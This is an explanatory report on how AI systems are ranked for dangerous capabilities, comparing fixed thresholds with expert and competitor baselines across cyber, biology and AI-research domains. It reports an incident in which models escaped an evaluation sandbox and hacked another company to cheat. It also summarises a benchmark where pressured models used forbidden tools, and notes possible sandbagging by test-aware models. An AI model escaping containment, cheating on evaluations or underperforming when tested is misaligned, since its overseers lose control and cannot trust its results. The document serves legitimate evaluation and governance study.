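# Ranking AI systems by dangerous capability: fixed thresholds and per-domain baselines

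## What is being ranked, and the two ways of scoring it

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could materially help cause severe harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or the knowledge to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Companies, government institutes and academic groups test for these abilities with evaluation suites, which are sets of tests run on several systems. Most suites cover more than one domain, or area of danger that is tested separately. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to improve AI. Each test yields a raw score, such as the percentage of tasks a system solved, and people then try to use the raw scores to judge which system is the most dangerous.

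Evaluators score systems in two ways. In absolute scoring, an evaluator judges every system against a standard that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on how people or other systems perform. In baseline-relative scoring, the evaluator compares each score with a reference performance in the same domain, such as human virologists' scores on a virology test. The two methods can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. No published study seems to have scored the same systems' dangerous capabilities both ways and compared the orders, so most of what anyone can say about the disagreement comes from the mathematics of combining scores, trials of how much AI helps people, and comparisons of other rankings.

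### Who ranks, and what for

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". It describes a gate, the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible for some actor, and a ladder of money, expertise, materials and access that the actor climbs to reach it. Every actor starts with some of the rungs, a state laboratory with most of them and a novice with few, and an AI system adds the ones it can. It adds more in cyber offence, where the whole operation happens on computers, than in biology, where somebody still has to obtain materials and do the bench work. It can't supply centrifuges or fissile material at all. So equally good scores in two domains can leave an attacker much closer to causing harm in one than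 in the other.

Developers use the results to decide on safeguards, usually one domain at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" capability in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "Critical" cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited preliminary evidence of those capabilities as one reason for strengthening its monitoring and containment during training.

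A developer in this position strictly needs only a threshold, but a regulator with more models than inspectors needs some way to rank them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes one for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Releases that exceed the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, releases level with them would get standard protocols, and releases well below them would get lighter checks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that businesses also read capability evaluations when deciding which jobs to give a system. It cautions that a single number is easy to act on, but knowing when and why a model fails is often more important.

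### Capability, safeguards and propensity

Capability is what a system can do. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and other measures that limit what a deployed system will do for its users. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Published rankings often mix the three. For example, if a tester asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen and gets nothing useful, the chatbot scores zero whether it doesn't know the answer or knows it and refuses.

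An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved capability, propensity and safeguards. According to CSIS's summary of the company's preliminary account, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability took capability, the only one of the three that a cyber test score measures. The cheating, which the operators had not intended, reflected the models' propensity. The containment that should have stopped them was a safeguard, and it failed.

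Some researchers doubt that "dangerous capability" is a good thing to measure. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the phrase conflates having an ability with behaving dangerously. In Burden's view, writing malware is a general programming ability applied to a bad task, and defenders use the same ability. Most people could do serious harm but don't, so Burden would prefer that evaluators identify the circumstances that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour. That seems right for harm a system might do on its own initiative. It is less convincing when a human attacker supplies the intention, because what matters then is how much the system can contribute once its safeguards fail.

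In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far propensity can differ from capability. They gave twelve models simulated jobs in four domains. In every scenario the model had two tools that would supposedly finish the job, one safe and one that its instructions explicitly warned it against using. The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time, then sent up to twelve messages of mounting pressure (deadlines, financial losses, threats to replace the model) and recorded whether the model ever used the forbidden tool. OpenAI's o3 did so in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Since the tools only simulated dangerous capabilities, a model needed no skill in virology or hacking to score badly.

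Across the models, the correlation between this score and general capability, taken from a public leaderboard, was about 0.10. (The paper's text and figure caption differ on whether the relationship is positive or negative.) Sehwag and colleagues conclude that propensity and capability are largely decoupled. The evidence for that is thin, because with only twelve models the data would fit a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. The leaderboard also measures general quality, not dangerous capability. The experiment does clearly show that a propensity ranking is fragile. When the forbidden tools had alarming names, o4-mini looked safer than o3-mini, scoring 15.8% against 33.2%. When the researchers gave the same tools harmless names, the order flipped, with o4-mini at 59.3% and o3-mini at 50.8%.

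Conventional risk management distinguishes inherent risk, the level before any protective measures, from residual risk, the level that remains after them (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A capability ranking is closer to a measure of inherent risk, but it still doesn't rank risk. The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies apply to capabilities, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes as only the source of risk. For harm to occur, someone must also want to cause it and have the means to do so.

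### Two ways of reading a score

An evaluator can report a system's raw score in one domain, *x*, in absolute terms or relative to a baseline. For an absolute score, the evaluator records whether *x* reaches a level *t* chosen beforehand, or where *x* falls on a fixed scale of tasks. For a relative score, the evaluator measures a reference performance *b* in the same domain and reports the difference *x − b*, the ratio *x/b*, or the share of the reference group that the system beats.

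The distinction predates AI evaluation. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each man's score with those of earlier trainees. According to *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), a retrospective by the testing specialist James Popham, this worked because the scores were well spread out and the military had a limited number of places to fill. After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which teachers revised their materials until nearly every student mastered them. Almost everyone then scored near the top, so percentiles meant nothing. In 1963 Glaser therefore distinguished norm-referenced measures, which depend on a "relative standard" of how other people did, from criterion-referenced measures, which depend on "an absolute standard of quality" (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, *Limited aspects of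 reality*, 2013). Fulcher and Svalberg take their illustration from a 1962 chapter by Glaser and David Klaus, in which a machinist is an apprentice, a journeyman or a master according to the jobs he can do, however good the other machinists in the shop may be.

Popham argues that the labels "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" describe interpretations of test scores, not the tests themselves. If a student gets 90% right on a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words, the criterion-referenced interpretation is that the student has mastered about 90% of the list. Under a norm-referenced interpretation, the same score might put the student at the 78th percentile or the 30th, depending on who else took the test. Likewise, an evaluator can compute both kinds of AI ranking from one set of raw scores on one evaluation suite, without running anything twice.

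Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traces how a "criterion" came to mean a pass mark. Glaser had described a continuum of proficiency, with behaviours marking the points along it. Around the same time, Robert Mager was telling teachers to include a minimum performance in every objective, such as labelling at least 40 bones of a skeleton, and later writers merged the two ideas. Popham, however, finds both meanings in Glaser's 1963 article. Glass thought the pass marks were arbitrary. He cited two reading-test items that both checked whether second-graders could recognise the spelling "ir", where 56% chose correctly for "firm" and 88% for "girl". A rule such as "eight out of ten correct" therefore means little until someone specifies the ten items.

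Absolute scoring of AI systems can take two forms. One lists the attacks a system can complete, in order of difficulty, which preserves the differences between systems. The other sets a threshold on that scale, which loses most of those differences because any two systems above the threshold score the same.

Burden thinks AI evaluation should move towards criterion-referenced measures, because norm-referencing requires a stable population and AI doesn't have one. Developers build only a few models at each scale, and the frontier keeps moving. Nobody can say whether two models with the same design and training data count as members of one species, or how fine-tuning affects membership. Psychometricians often define a test item's difficulty by how many people fail it, so if the population of test-takers changes every few months, the difficulties change too. Ordinary AI leaderboards are norm-referenced.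 Burden concedes that criterion-referencing is harder, since setting a fixed and sufficient standard requires a much better understanding of what is being measured.

The argument counts heavily against baselines made of other AI models, but less forcefully against a baseline of human experts. Virologists, for example, are a fairly stable population, and a model can be compared with them without being part of that population. Human baselines have a different weakness, which Burden also raises. A test that is a good sign of ability in humans may not be one in a machine. Computer programs have beaten most people at the pattern puzzles in intelligence tests since the 1990s, but no one considered those programs generally intelligent.

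### One standard or several, fixed or moving

People who argue about absolute and relative scoring often debate two questions at once. The first is whether all domains share a single standard or each has its own. The second is whether the standard stays fixed or moves as technology improves. The answers are independent, and all four combinations exist.

- One standard for all domains, fixed. OpenAI wrote its OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company draws the line for systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, whatever the domain.
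- One standard for all domains, moving. The inspection tiers in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* depend on where a release stands relative to the best closed models. A release that calls for an audit this year may need only a light check next year, without anyone having changed the rule.
- A standard for each domain, fixed. The score that a group of virologists achieved on a given date is one. So are two of OpenAI's "High" levels, which the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes. The level for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and the level for AI research compares a model's effect with researchers' 2024 baseline.
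- A standard for each domain, moving. Meta's February 2025 framework, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe it, sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat scenario. Once a rival's model enables the same scenario, the uniqueness is gone. (Williams and colleagues add that it's unclear how Meta applies this in practice.)

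OpenAI's biology level combines the two methods. It is a fixed threshold, but it is defined by comparison with what people could do without modern AI. Defining a dangerous capability in terms of weakened constraints also involves a comparison. Much of what companies call a fixed threshold is a baseline held constant.

Freezing the baseline matters a good deal. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already on offer and so moves as new ones are released. If an equally capable and less protected model is already public, holding another one back may prevent very little, which is a real argument for a moving baseline. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published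 safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. But with a moving baseline, every release can look like a small step from the last while the total danger climbs, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the growth could be exponential. European transport regulators have long used a moving standard, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That standard tightens as trains get safer, whereas a moving AI baseline loosens as more dangerous models become available.

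A moving baseline can also put systems in the wrong order within a single domain. An older system scored against an earlier, weaker baseline may show a bigger margin than a newer system that scores higher on the same test.

That problem doesn't arise when an evaluator tests two systems against the same baseline, in the same week and on the same suite. If one system scores higher in every domain, any rule that treats more capability as more danger will rank it first or call a tie, so the scoring method hardly matters. But if system A is stronger in biology and system B in cyber offence, someone has to decide how much cyber capability makes up for a given shortfall in biology, and there is no agreed answer. An evaluator who uses fixed thresholds treats reaching the biology threshold as equivalent to reaching the cyber one, while an evaluator who uses expert baselines treats matching a virologist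 as equivalent to matching a professional hacker. Nothing ensures that these two weightings agree. Percentages don't help, because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that 5% more fatal heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more fatal shark attacks.

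## Setting a fixed threshold

Setting a fixed threshold means describing a harm, naming the capability that would make it possible, picking a test of that capability, and deciding what score counts as crossing the threshold. Each step rests on an assumption that could be wrong. In their published policies, the large AI companies identify the harms and capabilities but give much less detail about the tests and scores.

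### From a harm to a score

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to lead to such harm. This method assumes that its analysts have thought of the paths that matter and agree on how much harm is severe. It also assumes that attackers are limited by lacking the capability. If ransomware gangs already break into more companies than they have time to extort, a model that breaks into networks adds little harm.

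Choosing a test also assumes that success on the test predicts success in the world. For cyber offence, the test is often a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to take over. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built one called The Last Ones. It takes 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, chose this range as their main cyber test because it covers a whole attack and the best models still failed many of their runs. They consider it the best public proxy available, though not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because top models already solved about 93% of it.

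The last thing to set is the score, and Glass's complaint about arbitrary pass marks applies to it. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this problem by setting the threshold at zero, so that a model crosses it by completing the whole attack even once. No model released before 2026 had done so, which makes zero easier to defend than a cut-off of, say, 5%. But whether a model ever finishes depends on how long it gets to try. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a budget of 100 million tokens part of the threshold.

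The threshold also requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep the verdict from depending on one lucky run. This doesn't work, because the lower end is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds, however many fail. A model that completes the attack one time in ten, on average, would still have about a 35% chance of failing all of its ten runs and escaping the threshold. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

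Google sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, which are meant to trigger a closer look before a model can reach that level between assessments. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may reset the alert threshold without changing the published critical level.

Companies also treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they can't show that it hasn't. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High level in biology but applied the label as a precaution. Anthropic made a similar provisional decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A label like "High" can mean that testers saw the capability or only that they couldn't rule it out, so it is a poor guide to which of two labelled models is more capable.

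### Three companies' thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, defines capability thresholds as levels that would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. The table below paraphrases the thresholds set by OpenAI (version 2 of its framework, April 2025), Google (version 3.1, April 2026) and Anthropic (version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, April 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic entries follow the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so its thresholds are due to change.

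| Domain | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: does comparable work against hardened targets with almost no human direction | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the engineering itself | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |
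| AI research | Critical: produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. Higher level: AI can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | Progress at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation |

OpenAI doesn't deploy a model rated High until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards during development once a model is rated Critical. Since the summer of 2026, the company has added checks that apply whether or not a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release.

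Google's 2026 version introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers stealth and awareness of whether the model is being tested or deployed, which might let it undermine human control. Google also has an exploratory level for manipulating people's beliefs, which is not one of OpenAI's three tracked domains. A ranking of models by how many thresholds they have crossed therefore depends on whose list is used.

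Because Anthropic's column has no cyber threshold, a ranking by official status in April 2026 would have put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did better on the cyber range The Last Ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described a worrying level of cyber capability but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. In April, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cyber offence and added safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Mythos Preview completed the range in six runs out of ten, against two out of ten for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

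The companies' wording is most similar for the lower level in biology, but that doesn't mean anyone can apply it. Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower level. It also says that the upper level's "significant help", taken literally, already describes "many models", which is not what it meant, and that it will probably revise the text. Its policy no longer names the tests in advance and instead calls for a compelling argument that the model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophe. An outsider can't rank two models by that standard without redoing the company's analysis.

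For cyber offence, OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google's depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world that has no generative AI. A model that can break into reasonably hardened company networks on its own meets OpenAI's definition. To apply Google's, an evaluator also has to ask who would use the model, whether they would have got in anyway, and how much damage each break-in does. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success does $4 million of damage. A model that raises their success rate from 50% to 52% adds $80 million of harm a year, which is serious but far below the billion-dollar scale of most definitions of catastrophe. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold and fall short of Google's without either company having made a mistake.

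Neither standard is completely fixed. What counts as a "reasonably hardened" target changes as companies improve their defences, and a model adds less harm if defenders use AI too. Google cites automated defence as one reason it does not ask for tighter security around models that reach its cyber level.

### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose to put both kinds of misuse threshold into the same unit. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts in a year (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). They do this with AI and without it, subtract, and add up the differences:

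*added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)*

If this worked in every domain, it would answer the question of how much cyber capability is worth a given amount of biological capability.

Their cyber calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack. For example, they assign ransomware and similar takeovers of large companies 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed, because Mythos Preview completed six of its ten runs on the range. For ransomware and similar takeovers, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 ×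 $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, it is $67.9 billion a year.

Very little of this is measured. The $500 billion comes from other researchers, who drew on victim surveys and security spending, and the range results are real. The rest is the authors' own judgement, as they say themselves:

- the division among the ten types of attack, which they adjusted until it added up to $500 billion
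- the number of extra attempts
- the success rates, including the decision to treat a score on a simulated network as criminals' success rate against real ones
- the multipliers for different kinds of release, which double the harm if anyone can download the model and cut it to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can use it

The paper also estimates the success rate for company takeovers a second way, by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% it uses, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

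The worked figures also leave out part of the formula. They include the harm from extra attempts, but not the harm from making existing attempts more likely to succeed. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm from company takeovers would be $32 billion, not $12 billion. The figures also exclude any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the most common attacks, the total would drop to about $31 billion.

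Anterola and colleagues claim only one firm result, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. They take the $1 billion figure from California's law on frontier AI, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. The result holds across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. It also holds if defensive AI cancels all the added harm from the most common attacks, since about $18 billion would remain. It would fail if there were about 70 times fewer extra attempts than they assume. An error that big seems unlikely, but there are no data to rule it out.

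The method does little to separate models. It puts expected harm at $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the range, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. The order is the same as on the range, but Mythos Preview completes the range three times as often as GPT-5.5 and its expected harm is only about a fifth higher. Even the model with no completed runs is about 50 times over the $1 billion threshold. Nearly three-quarters of the total for Mythos Preview comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, which the range doesn't test. To rank models by expected harm, an evaluator would have to measure how much each one helps with those crimes. A model that was better at fraud could then rank above one that was better at breaking into networks.

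The paper justifies its proposed threshold by the change from never completing a full attack to sometimes completing one, not by the dollar figures. The threshold would therefore stay the same even if every estimate of harm changed.

### Biology and AI research

For biology, Anterola and colleagues keep the formula but count casualties instead of dollars, and they don't produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from the idea to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. So far AI has helped mainly with the stages that depend on information. Multiplication limits how much this help raises the overall risk. If the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance of success, doubling the chance at the planning stage makes it two in a million. They warn against taking too much comfort from this, because some stages have alternative routes. Two independent routes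 with a 10% chance each give an attacker a 19% chance of getting through that stage. Automated laboratories and AI design tools may also be weakening the physical barriers.

They give no figure because nobody has observed any of the three quantities. In cyber offence, analysts can use breach reports to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, the success rate is unknown and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no outcomes to check the estimates against.

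Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, leaves room for models to score higher, and has been validated by more than one company. The closest are Anthropic's uplift trials, which compare how well people plan with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that the company had set beforehand. Testers judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so it isn't clear that Opus 4.5's true effect was below the threshold, or that the three models differed at all. A newer model may also recognise that it is in a trial and help less than it could.

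The paper specifies a future threshold for biology. It would apply when expert estimates, including their uncertainty, show a large enough increase in the chance of success and the increase comes from the physical and hands-on stages. The threshold would still be far above the 50 deaths in California's law, because the companies' levels concern mass casualties.

Faster AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner and make new systems harder to understand, but there is no particular attack to model and no historical precedent from which to estimate the harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore look for a rule that all three companies have implicitly accepted. They propose that a model crosses the threshold when it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

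The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models improved by about 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, they improved by 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate, below the threshold of five times. The earlier period has to stay fixed because, if the trend included recent results, steady acceleration would raise it too, and no model might ever appear to break it.

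The proposed rule is weaker than Anthropic's, although the paper presents the two as equivalent because five times the normal rate for three months yields as much extra progress as double the rate for a year. The arithmetic is right, but the equivalence holds only for those two combinations of rate and duration. A company whose models improved at three times the normal rate for a whole year would gain twice the extra progress that Anthropic's threshold requires, but would never meet the proposed threshold of five times the normal rate.

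A threshold on speed of improvement is also a strange basis for ranking models. It compares each company with its own past, so two models with the same score can fall on opposite sides of the threshold if one company used to improve more slowly. The jump from one model to the next also mostly reflects the work of people and earlier models, because the new model didn't yet exist to help with the research. The measure makes sense as a warning that something has changed at a company, but it doesn't show which of two models is better at AI research.

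Cyber offence has a result in dollars a year, biology has a plan for a future estimate, and AI research has a ratio of speeds. The expected-harm method doesn't yet provide a way to convert between the three domains.

### When every model passes

Even within one domain, a fixed test can rank models only for a while. When the test is new and hard, nearly every model scores zero. The scores later spread out, but eventually the best models all score near 100% and the test is saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish them. Any threshold also creates ties, but an evaluator can break those by going back to the raw scores, which doesn't work on a saturated test because the raw scores are tied too.

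In cyber offence the cycle has become very short. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts (a later evaluation found six of ten). AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, a better defended network with no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had taken over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run fail because of an infrastructure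 fault.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats from the institute. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start. The institute also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. These caveats matter for judging how dangerous the models would be in practice, but they matter less for ranking them.

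The two Astra models tie on completed runs, with 12 successes out of 12 each, but they may not be equally capable, because that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 100%. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Speed and cost have some bearing on danger, because faster attacks leave defenders less time and cheaper ones are open to more people. But cost depends partly on what a company charges for its model, so a ranking by cost could change when prices change.

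The range has the opposite effect on the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, making it look as large as a gap can be. A complete takeover requires many successes in a row, so small differences in reliability compound. If an attack had 32 independent steps, a model with a 99% chance of succeeding at each would finish about 72% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would finish about 3% of the time. A test made of separate problems gives a more graded measure. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes such a test, FrontierCyber, which the firm ran in cooperation with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The models rank in the same order as on Zero Energy, but here the older model shows some ability and the newer one still fails most of the challenges.

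The order can also depend on which fixed test is used. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed six runs to GPT-5.5's two, although both models averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Both differences could be due to chance. Two equally good models would differ by at least four completed runs about one time in nine, and the gap on the expert tasks is under three percentage points. Still, evaluators who had picked different tests in advance would have reported opposite orders.

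A set of tasks of increasing difficulty stays useful longer than a single test, because the harder tasks can still separate models that pass all the easier ones. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was completing 73% of the expert tasks. For biology and chemistry, the department describes a milestone in which AI systems now help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. A milestone like that can rank the models that have passed it only by the date they passed, which depends partly on when each model was released and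 tested.

Evaluators can extend a ranking by adding harder tests, but scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the old one unless some of the same models are run on both. AISI's failed runs with GPT-5.6 Sol are useful for that reason. Without them, nobody could tell whether the Astra models' results reflected the difficulty of Zero Energy or the models' ability.

Companies' own scales can also run out of levels. According to Axios, OpenAI said it decided to rewrite its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The framework has no level above Critical.

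## Choosing a baseline within each domain

An evaluator who scores systems against baselines can skip most of the steps in setting a threshold. The evaluator needs a reference performance in each domain, but doesn't have to define a harm, and the scores have no top level. The choice of reference doesn't change how two systems rank within a domain, because the evaluator subtracts the same number from both scores or divides both by it. It matters a good deal across domains, however, because it affects how much each domain counts relative to the others. Evaluators usually take the reference from experts, from people working without AI, or from other models.

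### Experts

An expert baseline is the score that specialists get on the same test. The best-known one in biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, built the test. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work about what had gone wrong in an experiment or what to do next, and many of the questions included an image. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The baseline is 22.1%, the average score of virologists on questions from the areas they considered their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each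 of them had answered.

The test's design explains much of why people scored only 22% on questions about their own speciality. The web-search filter removed the easier questions, and the marking is strict. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question offers between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the correct ones. A virologist who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, will get the whole question right only 22% of the time. To match o3's score, a model has to be right about 85% of the time on each statement. That model's score is twice the virologist's when marked by question, but about 15% higher when marked by statement.

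SecureBio also attributes the gap to the answer keys, which record what a few virologists agreed on. Individual virologists were worse than expected at finding that consensus, while the models were surprisingly good at it. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, which virologists normally do when an experiment fails. A small team might have scored well above 22%, so the baseline fits a lone specialist better than a state laboratory.

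How capable a model seems also depends on how the evaluator expresses the comparison. The table shows the difference and the ratio, both calculated from SecureBio's figures, and the share of virologists that each model beat.

| Model | Raw score | Points above experts' average | Ratio to experts' average | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 21.7 | 1.98 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 15.5 | 1.70 | 81% |
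| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 11.5 | 1.52 | 75% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ. The last column is the fairest, since it compares each virologist with the model on the same questions. It also reaches its maximum first, because a model that beats every virologist stays at 100% however much it improves.

The definition of an expert also varies. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the experts in biology and chemistry have PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know much less about laboratory technique than a working virologist. Including policy specialists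 probably lowers the baseline, which would make every model look more dangerous.

The choice of questions can even change which domain looks worse. The institute has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on which experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. On the troubleshooting questions within those sets, the experts did better in biology (44%) than in chemistry (38%). A model that scored 50% on everything would be 32% better than the experts in biology and 4% better in chemistry on the full sets. On the troubleshooting questions alone, it would be 14% better in biology and 32% better in chemistry. Real models have already passed these baselines. On the full biology set, the best models were 40% below the experts in 2022 and 60% above them in 2025.

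In cyber offence, the UK AI Security Institute grades tasks by experience, with expert level typically meaning more than ten years, but doesn't report measured human scores. "Expert level" therefore means different things in the two domains. A model can reach it in biology while getting most of the questions wrong, because it only has to beat an average of 38%, whereas in cyber offence it has to complete tasks that would challenge a seasoned professional.

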